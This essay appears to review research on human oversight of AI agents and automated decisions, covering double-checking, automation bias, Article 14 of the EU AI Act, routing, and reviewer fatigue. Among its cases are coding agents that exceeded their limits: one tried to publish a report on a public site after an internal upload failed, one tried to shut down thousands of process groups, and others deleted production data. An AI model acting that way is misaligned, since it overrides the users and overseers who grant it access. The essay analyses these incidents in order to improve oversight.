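Hospitals often require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before one of them gives it to a patient. According to the systematic review *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, the two checks can be independent or "primed", meaning the second nurse confirms what the first has told them. Two signatures on a chart don't show which kind of check took place. The review also lists reasons nurses skip the check, including interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse, and a belief that it isn't necessary.

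Staff checks can be very incomplete. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared and gave an opioid in a simulation with deliberate hazards. They performed a median of one of the seven steps in the double check. The most common step was checking the dose, which 48% did, and fewer than 30% did any of the others. This differs from social loafing, in which a person does the check badly, because many of these participants skipped most of the check.

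It is therefore hard to say how well double-checking works when people do it properly. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking leads to fewer medication errors than single-checking. Most of the reviewed studies neither defined independent checking nor measured whether nurses did it, so they can't show that independent checks fail. The intensive-care study reports a 30% lower risk of omitted doses where staff had double-checked, but staff may find time for double checks mainly on calmer shifts, when they would forget fewer doses anyway.

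In breast screening, two radiologists can read the same mammogram separately. Cymek summarises mixed results for this practice, which is often cited as a success for redundant checking. Some studies found that two readers detected slightly more cancers than one, while others found no difference or concluded that the additional false alarms outweighed the benefit. In a Dutch study, hiding the first radiologist's result from the second led to a marginally higher detection rate and slightly more false alarms. None of these studies measured effort directly, so a small benefit could reflect loafing, shared blind spots, or cancers that hardly anyone could have seen.

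### Independent readings and a rule for disagreement

The double checks with the best results were in Cymek's first experiment and the chemical-plant study with hidden verdicts. In both, the second checker had to search for errors without knowing what the first had found. Hiding verdicts seems to help most when people have other work to do, and it helped only slightly in the Dutch screening study, where reading mammograms was the main task.

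The other feature of Cymek's study is that a target counted as found if either inspector marked it, so nobody had to persuade a partner. Nurses and pilots have to agree on what to do, and a correct objection can fail to change the decision. Cymek cites interview studies in which nurses and other health workers described deferring to authority and feeling less responsible during double checks.

The rule for handling disagreements can change the outcome as much as adding a reviewer. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of flawed outputs and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones, and their mistakes are independent.

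| Rule | Flawed outputs missed | Sound outputs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 5% |
| Flag if either objects | 4% | 9.75% |
| Flag only if both object | 36% | 0.25% |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 10.4% | 0.73% |

If an organisation uses two reviewers and acts only when both object, it misses nearly twice as many flaws as it would with one reviewer. If it acts when either objects, it misses few flaws but almost doubles its false alarms. That is a serious problem in breast screening, where only three to five women in a thousand have cancer, so almost everyone screened is healthy and could receive a false alarm. Sending disagreements to a third reviewer reduces both kinds of mistake compared with a single reviewer, but it takes the most labour. It also can't catch an error that the first two reviewers both missed, because the third sees only the cases where they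 disagree.

It is probably better to let either reviewer block an agent's action when a miss could destroy data and a false alarm delays work by a few minutes. The two reviewers should also have different knowledge where possible. A security specialist and the developer who knows the project are less likely to miss the same problem than two developers from the same team.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

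European law includes both a duty concerning automation bias and a requirement for two human checkers. The duty is in paragraph 4 of the article on human oversight, whose current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Companies that supply high-risk AI systems must deliver them in a way that enables overseers to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on the output. The paragraph also covers understanding the system's limits, interpreting and overriding its output, and stopping it.

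In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say they believe the Act's provision on automation bias is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They point out that it places the duty on providers, while deployers, the organisations that use the system, control many causes of the bias, such as workload and training. A separate article requires deployers to assign competent, trained and supported overseers but doesn't mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts could plausibly read the two articles together and conclude that deployers have a similar duty.

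They also warn that providers may treat the duty as a requirement to print a notice. In the experiment by Skitka and colleagues, training about automation bias made people follow wrong directions less often, but they missed just as many problems when the automation didn't alert them. So even proper training may solve only part of the problem, and a notice would presumably help less.

Enforcement will be difficult because awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision rarely proves automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could look for signs such as decisions made too quickly. But the circuit-board students took as long as the others and still found fewer defects, so normal timing wouldn't show that people were paying attention. Providers might also respond by encouraging overseers to reject too many correct outputs, which could harm the people those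 decisions affect.

Paragraph 5 contains the two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as using a camera to match a face in a crowd against a database. A deployer may not act on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so it may not cover some of the uses where a false match would do the most harm.

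None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them without changing the wording of Article 14. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include remote biometric identification;
- 2 August 2028 for AI systems in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I;
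- 2 August 2030 for systems already on the market before those dates and intended for public authorities.

Other systems already on the market are covered only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date. The Commission may also limit Article 14 for some Annex I products where another EU law gives equal or better protection. The same amendments softened a general duty to train staff, so companies must support AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

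The two-person rule has one feature of a good double check because it settles what happens when the checkers disagree. Both must confirm the match, so either can block it. If each reviewer wrongly confirmed 20% of false matches and their mistakes were independent, only 4% would get through. Two reviewers will also reject more correct matches than one reviewer would, but that seems reasonable when the alternative is acting against the wrong person.

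It is less certain that the checks must be independent. "Separately" suggests that each person must do their own check, but the paragraph does not expressly forbid showing the second person the first one's verdict. A deployer could easily end up with something like the nurses' primed check, especially if the reviewers have other work to do.

Even if the reviewers never speak, both start from the system's proposed match, much as both members of a cockpit crew look at the same aid. A face-recognition system's false matches are also likely to be people who look alike, which can fool both reviewers. If one false match in ten were close enough to fool anyone, about 11% of false matches would get through, by the earlier calculation. None of the experiments described here tested two people verifying a biometric match, so it is unknown how often the same false match would fool both. A deployer could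 estimate this by giving pairs of reviewers known false matches and counting how many both confirm.

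## Which decisions to send to a human reviewer

A two-person rule requires people to do more checking. If each review request lowers the attention people give to the next, an organisation might catch more errors by asking them to review decisions less often.

Suppose a coding agent takes 300 actions in a day, ten of them dangerous, and a rough filter selects 100 that include nine of the ten. A developer who has to approve only those 100 catches 60% of the dangerous ones, or 5.4 on average. A developer who has to approve all 300 reads less carefully and catches 40%, or 4 on average. The extra 200 requests include only one more dangerous action, and having to review them makes the developer more likely to miss the other nine.

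Sending a reviewer extra requests backfires in this way whenever it lowers the catch rate by a larger proportion than it raises the number of dangerous actions the reviewer sees. Here the catch rate fell by a third, while the number of dangerous actions rose by only a ninth.

### A simulated reviewer who gets tired

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 possible actions by a coding agent, 83 of which Turan had labelled as needing approval or blocking. Simple rules or a language model gave each action a risk score. The software allowed actions that scored below a threshold and sent the rest to a simulated reviewer, whose chance of catching a dangerous action at the ℓ-th request was

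r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 requests, catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th, and catches 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Capacity (C) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
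| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, the best policy sent 80 of the 125 actions to the reviewer and let through about 35 of the 83 dangerous ones. Sending all 125 let through about 47 dangerous ones.

Turan tested no people, and the result follows from the fatigue the model assumes. It also depends on the order of the requests. Even an exhausted reviewer in this model catches 20% of dangerous actions, so an extra request does harm only by delaying later ones until the reviewer is more tired. If the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, sending the others afterwards would do no harm. An agent that stops for approval usually can't let the reviewer choose the order, but someone reviewing a day's finished work could start with the riskiest items.

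The assumption that fresh reviewers are perfect matters even more. Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. If we multiply the simulated reviewer's catch rates by 0.17, the best share of requests to send is still 64%, but 90% of dangerous actions get through at that share, compared with 93% when everything is sent. Choosing the ideal share would therefore hardly help with reviewers this poor.

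Some evidence supports the assumed decline. In Yu and colleagues' study, code reviewers asked for changes in 11.2% of their earlier reviews and 5.6% of their later ones, though the agents' code may have improved. But the simulated reviewer never recovers, whereas people's attention to warnings partly returns after a rest. A study of real reviewers would have to measure both the decline and the recovery before anyone could use the model to set a limit.

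### What people added to an automated check

Asking people less often sacrifices little safety if software already catches what they would have caught. Anthropic ran its classifier on the same dangerous commands that its 1,053 testers saw. It reported the totals and how often the classifier and the testers each caught a command the other missed, so we can work out how often both caught it and how often both missed it.

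| | People blocked it | People approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

People caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about

116 × 143/1,053 ≈ 16.

Chance would not easily produce a gap this large. The most likely explanation is that commands that look harmless to the classifier also tend to look harmless to people. Blocking a command when either the classifier or the person objected would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

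This is good evidence against relying on hurried approvals by people like these testers, but much weaker evidence about experts working on systems they know. A specialist who could catch 60% of the classifier's misses would stop another 70 commands and raise the combined catch rate to about 96%.

The experiment also used clearly dangerous commands, so it can't show who would do better with an unfamiliar kind of failure. The classifier missed 12% of synthetic attacks in tests by the safety company Apollo Research, and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Some mistakes also depend on what the user meant, as with the request to clean up old branches, and the user is the best judge of that. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

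Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. The agent did serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, in 6.3% of the manual-approval sessions and 2.4% of the auto-mode sessions. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval. The percentages also leave out sessions that the pipeline didn't flag, so they don't show how often either mode led to harm overall.

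### Approving the plan instead of each command

One way to ask less often is to have the user approve a plan before the agent starts. This replaces dozens of decisions with one, about something the user probably has opinions on. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than individual requests. *Waypoint* (2026) describes a similar system, HULA, which requires engineers to approve a plan listing the files to change before the agent writes any code. In one deployment, engineers approved 82% of the plans HULA successfully generated.

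Reviewers may still miss a plan's faults. *Waypoint* points out that a list of steps shows what the agent intends to do, but not which steps rest on guesses about the existing code. It also cites evidence that reviewing a plausible plan can increase misplaced trust.

The agent may also depart from the plan. Anthropic describes an incident in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but the classifier stopped it. A user reviewing the plan to "upload the report" would have had no reason to object, because the danger arose only after the upload failed.

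Plan approval could therefore make the later review worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. Some of *Waypoint*'s participants did the same to save effort when reviewing code. *Waypoint* keeps the plan visible afterwards, alongside evidence of what the agent did, so that people can compare the two.

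The assistant in *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) lets people shape the plan and then approve or change the result of each step. This gives them a chance to notice departures from the plan, but they must also answer many of the requests that approving it was supposed to prevent.

### Routing by risk or uncertainty

Another approach is to send people only the cases that most need them. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI rater searched the web and judged whether each sentence was accurate, repeating the process 50 times per sentence. The researchers measured the rater's confidence as the share of runs that gave the most common verdict.

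The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences, and the majority vote of human raters on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for those sentences alone raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. It rose to 91.3% when people could also see the evidence the AI rater had found. (The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences, so the gain may be slightly flattering, though a range of thresholds gave some improvement.)

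People therefore improved the results by judging about 15% of the sentences. The AI rater was wrong on about 40% of those, compared with 12% overall, so routing should also weaken the prevalence effect. Routing helps with incentives too. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the final result, the cost of keeping people trying grows without limit as AI errors disappear. Reviewers who see mostly doubtful cases have more errors to find. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative reports that, for a similar reason, oversight is cheaper when an AI system is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others.

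The weakness of routing is that it misses errors the model makes with high confidence. Jain and colleagues' AI rater had fairly well-calibrated confidence, but we can calculate from its accuracy that it made about 236 errors, of which only about 111 were among the 280 doubtful sentences. The other 125, more than half, never reached the human reviewers, so even careful reviewing could not have caught them.

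Uncertainty also isn't the same as risk. Suppose an agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wiping a database, which would take 10,000 minutes to repair, and a one-in-five chance of writing a clumsy sentence, which would take two. If a reviewer catches half of such mistakes, asking about the database saves

0.001 × 0.5 × 10,000 = 5 minutes

on average, and asking about the sentence saves 0.2 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.2 minutes. If each request takes a minute, only the database is worth asking about, even though the agent is far surer of it. That minute should also include the cost of paying less attention to later requests, which nobody has measured for this kind of work.

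People may also disagree about what is risky. Turan had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes. The cautious one called 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one called 87 safe. Although these reviewers were simulated, an organisation that routes decisions by risk still has to choose whose attitude to apply.

Breast screening provides the largest real test of routing. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report the final results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard reading by two radiologists or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software used a risk score to decide whether one or two radiologists would read each examination. About 90% went to one, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, and the number of readings fell by about 44%.

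Even so, screening found 80.5% of the known cancers in the AI group, compared with 73.8% with standard reading. Healthy women were no more likely to get a false alarm. Cancers that appeared between screening rounds were no more common, at 1.55 per thousand women compared with 1.76 with standard reading.

The trial shows that a second human reading isn't needed for every case. However, the software also marked suspicious areas on the images, so routing alone may not explain the better detection. A radiologist also still looked at every examination, which is much more cautious than letting an agent take most actions without human approval.

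A "low risk" label could also make the remaining reader less careful. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a study of ten breast-screening readers. Of the cancers that the AI system missed, the typical reader found 71% without its prompts and 39% with them. The study deliberately included many AI errors, so the drop may be a different size in ordinary screening.

It is also unclear how well these results apply to coding agents. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely tested whether findings about reviewing an AI system's suggestions also hold for reviewing its actions.

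### Sampling and sandboxing

If people see only the cases a model flags, they can't learn how often it is wrong about the rest. They can estimate this by checking a random sample of the unflagged cases. In Jain and colleagues' data, a sample of 100 sentences that the AI rater was confident about would contain about eight that it got wrong. The people checking the sample would need to be better than the ordinary raters, who were less accurate than the AI rater on such sentences.

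Sampling is much less useful for rare disasters. If one action in a thousand is dangerous, a random sample of 100 has only about a 10% chance of including one, and a sample of about 3,000 is needed for a 95% chance. Sampling after the fact also can't prevent harm from the actions it examines, but it is useful for checking whether the routing works.

Hospitals' use of one commercial model shows what can go wrong without such audits. The model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and Sánchez writes that hundreds of American hospitals used it before anyone had independently evaluated it. A study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't easily work out either figure.

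Organisations can sample human decisions as well. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) argues that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than the company's policy states. It recommends examining how long approvals take and how often people reject or edit proposals, and checking the quality of a sample of reviews.

Many approval requests are unnecessary if the agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't affect real systems. A developer doesn't have to approve the deletion of a temporary file if the agent can only delete copies. Mitchell and colleagues recommend specifying what an agent may do without approval, and letting it finish a unit of work before a person reviews the whole batch. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes a website whose agent can't publish pages or write to the live database, and can only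 propose changes for someone to review.

Running an agent in a sandbox reduces the harm it can do on its own, but the changes it proposes may still be wrong. A sandbox also doesn't cover work that has to happen outside it, such as managing live systems. Anthropic reports that one of its agents tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Actions on live systems still need some kind of check, and the reviewer's limited attention is better spent on them than on commands that a backup could undo.

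### Whether people who review less lose their skill

All these methods give people less practice, which could make them worse at the cases they still receive. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a survey in which 77% of American physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find abnormal growths. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

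The 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the two periods, so differences between the patients might explain some of the fall. The later period had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, but that difference would tend to make the fall smaller. Zhou notes that other differences may remain, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking.

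Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, found no lasting loss in Norway. Thirteen doctors performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before it and 27.2% after. Less experienced doctors went from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase disappeared once the analysis took account of which doctor did each examination. (The three with the lowest initial rates did few examinations in the last period.)

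Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more growths with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

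Neither colonoscopy study tests the effect of sending reviewers only the doubtful cases. The doctors kept performing whole examinations, whereas reviewers under that arrangement would do fewer reviews. The studies are therefore closer to evidence about working with an assistant than about lack of practice.

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised experiments with 1,222 participants. People who had about ten minutes of AI help with tasks such as arithmetic or reading comprehension did worse once it was removed, and gave up more often, than people who had never had it. Ten minutes is too short a time to forget arithmetic, so this looks more like a loss of patience than of skill. It could still matter when an AI system sends a difficult case to a reviewer who has got used to quick answers.

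*The Institutional Window* (2026) offers a model of how much practice people need. Let h be the share of cases a person works through properly, π the share the AI system gets wrong, φ the skill gained from working through one of its failures, and γ the skill lost each time the person simply accepts an output. Skill does not decline if φπh is at least γ(1 − h), which means

h ≥ γ/(φπ + γ).

If people learn twice as much from a failure as they lose from a case they don't examine, they have to work through 91% of cases to offset the loss when their AI system fails 5% of the time. When it fails 1% of the time, they have to work through 98%. A more reliable AI system would then leave almost no room for asking people less often.

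That conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI system's failures. If the model also includes learning from correct outputs, and checking one teaches half as much as working through a failure, the required share falls to about 49% at a 5% failure rate and 50% at 1%. The required share still rises as the AI system improves, but negligibly.

Reviewing may build skill. Jain and colleagues' human raters got 75.1% of sentences right without help in the first wave of experiments and 82.7% in the third, after more practice. Some of the weaker raters may have dropped out, but there is no sign that repeated checking wore the raters down.

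Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers regularly do the underlying task without AI. Both routine and doubtful cases would be useful practice, because a reviewer who sees only doubtful cases may forget what ordinary work looks like. An organisation could find out how much practice its reviewers need by giving them different amounts and testing them on cases with known answers.

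## How to design each check

Even a skilled reviewer who receives the right cases can miss errors because of how an organisation designs the check. Some proposed remedies make reviewing faster or more pleasant without making it more effective. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. For someone reviewing AI output, that reduction depends mostly on how many errors they catch.

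### A redesigned interface that caught no more errors

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people reviewing an agent that browses the web. The agent leaves a trace, a record of its plan, its actions and the reasons for them, with screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

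In the first study, people ran three tasks at once and checked the results. Of the attempts they completed with the agent, 1 of 9 pizza orders, 5 of 10 lists of tuna appetisers and 10 of 12 comparisons of aquarium ticket prices were wrong. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three people noticed, but none worked out the right answer. Most participants found the trace long and repetitive. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway.

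The second study tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a cited summary linked each statement to a screenshot, and a "specification" listed the agent's assumptions and the task's requirements, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the specification. Each figure comes from only 23 judgments, and each display had its own tasks, so the specification may have scored highest because its tasks were easier. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process looked reasonable.

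For the third study, the researchers built the specification into the full trace, highlighted the evidence, and linked the two. Twelve new people each judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
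| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when catching an error (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that the new display had no meaningful effect on accuracy. People caught the same number of errors with it as with the old display, by our counts in the second and third rows, which we calculated from the published averages. Accuracy was slightly higher only because there were two fewer false alarms. But people who missed an error were more confident with the new display than with the old one, and more confident than people who caught an error.

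The ticks may partly explain this result. The researchers added them by hand based on the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly claimed to have met a requirement, the display showed a green tick. Many participants also did the task themselves in a browser, which may have reduced the difference between the displays. With 12 people, the study could have missed a moderate improvement, and the time saving is uncertain too. Still, a company that had only timed its reviewers and asked how sure they felt would have concluded that the new display improved oversight.

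### One recorded check against memory distrust

People who doubt a past check tend to repeat it, and in the stove experiments repeated checking made participants doubt their memory more. One remedy is to check once against a written criterion, record the evidence, and stop. For a change to billing software, the criterion might be "a charge followed by an equal refund leaves a balance of zero", and the record might be "entered 40 and −40, balance 0". A reviewer who later wonders whether they tested refunds can read the record instead of running the test again.

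This remedy is inferred from the mechanism, and nobody has shown that it works for people who review AI output. The closest evidence is Coles and colleagues' finding that distrust appears after two to five checks of a stove, which suggests that a single check should do little harm. But a reviewer who checks a hundred changes once each is still repeating a routine, so their memory of each check may become vague. The note helps because they don't have to rely on that memory.

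The reviewer's note should describe evidence. People can tick a box marked "reviewed" without looking, but it is harder to write down a test result without running the test. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends listing the claims a reviewer has to establish and attaching to each one a test or other check that could prove it false. An explanation from the agent counts only if it makes such a check possible.

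The rule to stop needs an exception for new evidence. Reviewers should reopen a change if another test fails or they think of a requirement that nobody has checked. A vague feeling that they didn't look is a poor reason to reopen it when the note shows they did.

The main drawback is the time it takes. At 30 seconds each, a hundred notes a day would take 50 minutes, so it makes sense to write them only where a miss would be serious. Writing a note also can't help a reviewer who chose the wrong test, and it may make them more confident in the result.

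### Changing prompts against habituation

The best test of changing a warning's appearance is Vance and colleagues' three-week experiment with phone apps. By the end, the variation was preventing nearly half of the mistakes that students would otherwise have made. Anderson and colleagues also found in brain scans that people habituated less to warnings that changed.

Neither study involved AI agents. The students saw only a few warnings a day, whereas a busy developer may face hundreds of prompts. At that pace, people might also get used to the variation.

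A prompt's appearance should probably reflect the command's risk, since a new colour alone doesn't help anyone understand the command. For example, a request to delete shared files would look different from a request to read one, and would list the files it would delete. This is an inference, but it addresses both inattention and the incidents in which a prompt showed a command without its effects.

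Varied prompts are easy to build, but they may slow people down, and users who are used to changing prompts might find it harder to spot a fake one. Varied prompts also probably won't reduce memory distrust much, because in the laboratory only strong changes to the checked objects protected people's confidence.

### Breaks and rotation against lost vigilance

Breaks helped the observers in Mackworth's clock experiments. European aviation security rules normally limit people who search X-ray images of luggage to 20 minutes at a time, followed by at least 10 minutes away from the images.

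That limit may be stricter than necessary. In a four-month field study by Buser and colleagues (2023), 22 airport screeners worked for up to 60 minutes at a time. Their detection rate stayed stable when the workload was low or average, but when the workload was high, they worked faster and caught fewer threats as time went on. If the same is true of code review, a long queue may hurt detection more than a long session does, and a break won't help much if the queue grows in the meantime.

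Mitchell and colleagues argue for rotating the people who oversee AI agents and training them to recognise signs of fatigue, but their paper doesn't test either policy. If rotation works, it should work best when the next task is of a different kind, because habituation weakens attention only to what is familiar. Moving from one queue of permission prompts to another wouldn't give overseers a real rest.

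Reviewers who take ten minutes off for every 20 minutes of checking spend a third of their time away from checking, although they can do other work in that time. Rotation also requires more people who know the system well enough to review it.

### Seeded errors against rarity

Airports also use threat image projection, in which software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and then tells the screener whether they caught the fake. The equivalent for AI review is to seed deliberate errors among the real items. Seeding is clearly useful for measuring reviewers' catch rate, which nobody can calculate from real errors because the unnoticed ones aren't counted.

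Seeding flaws could also improve detection by making flaws less rare. Suppose the earlier reviewer, who has a d′ of 2, checks 100 changes a day, one of them flawed, and that a miss is as bad as a false alarm. Adding ten changes with seeded flaws raises the share of flawed changes from 1% to 10%. Using the best criterion for each share, the reviewer then catches about 46% of the real flaws instead of 10%, but raises about two false alarms a day instead of almost none.

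Some laboratory evidence supports this. In experiments by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, short bursts of frequent targets with feedback made people more willing to report later, rare targets. So seeding probably makes people readier to report a target without improving their ability to tell targets from non-targets.

The benefit of seeding errors depends on how closely they resemble real ones. If they are crude, reviewers will learn to recognise them, and the measured catch rate will overstate how well reviewers catch real errors. Writing a steady supply of plausible flaws takes skill, and every seeded item adds to the reviewer's load. A seeded error could also end up in the finished product. Anthropic avoided this in its approval study by changing only the text on the screen.

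### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

The evidence is mixed on whether having people reach their own verdict before seeing the AI's reduces automation bias. It is an obvious precaution, since people can't copy an answer they haven't seen.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested when to show people an AI system's diagnosis in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, a Columbia-led study that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. They asked 623 members of the public to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, and 153 primary care doctors to diagnose a wider range of skin conditions. Some people judged each image alone and then saw the AI system's diagnosis. Others saw the diagnosis first and then reconsidered the image with the diagnosis hidden.

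The order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group, but it did seem to affect deference. Xu and colleagues called people deferential if they were right only on cases where the AI system was right. Among doctors who received explanations from a language model, the deferential share was 19 percentage points higher when the AI system went first. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* presents this as a weak point in doctors' resistance to bad advice.

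That result is fragile. With 153 doctors divided among eight conditions, a 19-point difference is about four people. The measure is also noisy, because the doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without help. A doctor who ignored the AI system on two cases it got wrong would still get both wrong about 78% of the time (0.885²), and so could count as deferential. The published abstract, listed on Stanford's *All Publications* page, says only that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias".

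*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial with 70 physicians, found no advantage in forming a judgment before consulting the AI. Some physicians used a customised version of GPT-4 from the start, and others used it only after writing their own assessment. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that was not significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher.

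However, GPT-4 alone scored 87%, while physicians using conventional resources scored 75%. When an AI system is that much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more will tend to raise their scores. The trial therefore provides little evidence about which order catches more of the AI's errors.

Everett and colleagues also noticed signs that the physicians' answers had influenced GPT-4, even though it had been told to analyse each case independently. An organisation that uses an AI reviewer as a second opinion should hide the person's verdict from the AI as well.

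Judging first added about 92 seconds per case among physicians who followed the instructions. At that rate, a hundred code changes would take about two and a half hours longer.

It is also harder to apply to code, because the AI's answer is what the reviewer has to check. The nearest equivalent is to decide what a correct change must do, and what input would expose a faulty one, before reading the agent's summary. Reviewers would then have something of their own to compare with the code, which the programmers studied by Dissanayake and colleagues mostly lacked. Nobody has tested whether this helps.

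### Prompts that force deliberation

Cognitive forcing means designing a tool so that people have to think before they can accept its advice. One version has people make their own judgment first, and another asks them why the advice might be wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, compared several such designs with ordinary explanations in an experiment with 199 people. The forcing designs significantly reduced over-reliance on the AI.

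People gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that chose by user satisfaction would tend to pick the least effective design. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

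A gentler approach is to leave the explanation incomplete, so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two studies of this. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. But people can easily check answers to these tasks once they try, and a subtle fault in a large program is harder to check for.

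None of these experiments shows how people respond to the hundredth prompt of the day. If reviewers had to answer "Why might this be wrong?" after every change, they would probably soon start entering "n/a", because people can habituate to a forcing prompt as they do to any other. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* suggests showing the prompt when a reviewer is about to accept a change, and only where a shallow check is likely and a mistake would be serious. It also recommends an emergency bypass that records who used it and why, since people look for ways around controls that slow them down.

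### Explanations, warnings and feedback

Explanations are a popular remedy, but they can make people follow wrong advice more often. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with the public, a language model's explanation raised accuracy by 13.4 points when the AI system was right and lowered it by 21.1 when it was wrong. With only a prediction and a confidence level, the changes were 8.6 and −14.6. The AI system was right on ten of the twelve images, so the average gain from the explained version was

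(10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1)/12 ≈ 7.7 points,

compared with about 4.7 for the bare prediction. Explanations therefore look better on average accuracy and worse on resisting errors. By the same arithmetic, they would come out ahead on average whenever the AI system was right more than about 58% of the time. An overseer whose job is to catch its mistakes should prefer the bare prediction.

Doctors in that study were so seldom right without help that wrong advice could lower their accuracy only slightly, so they appeared to resist it. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that doctors did best with no explanation. They scored about 8 points higher than doctors who got the language model's explanations, but that difference could easily be chance.

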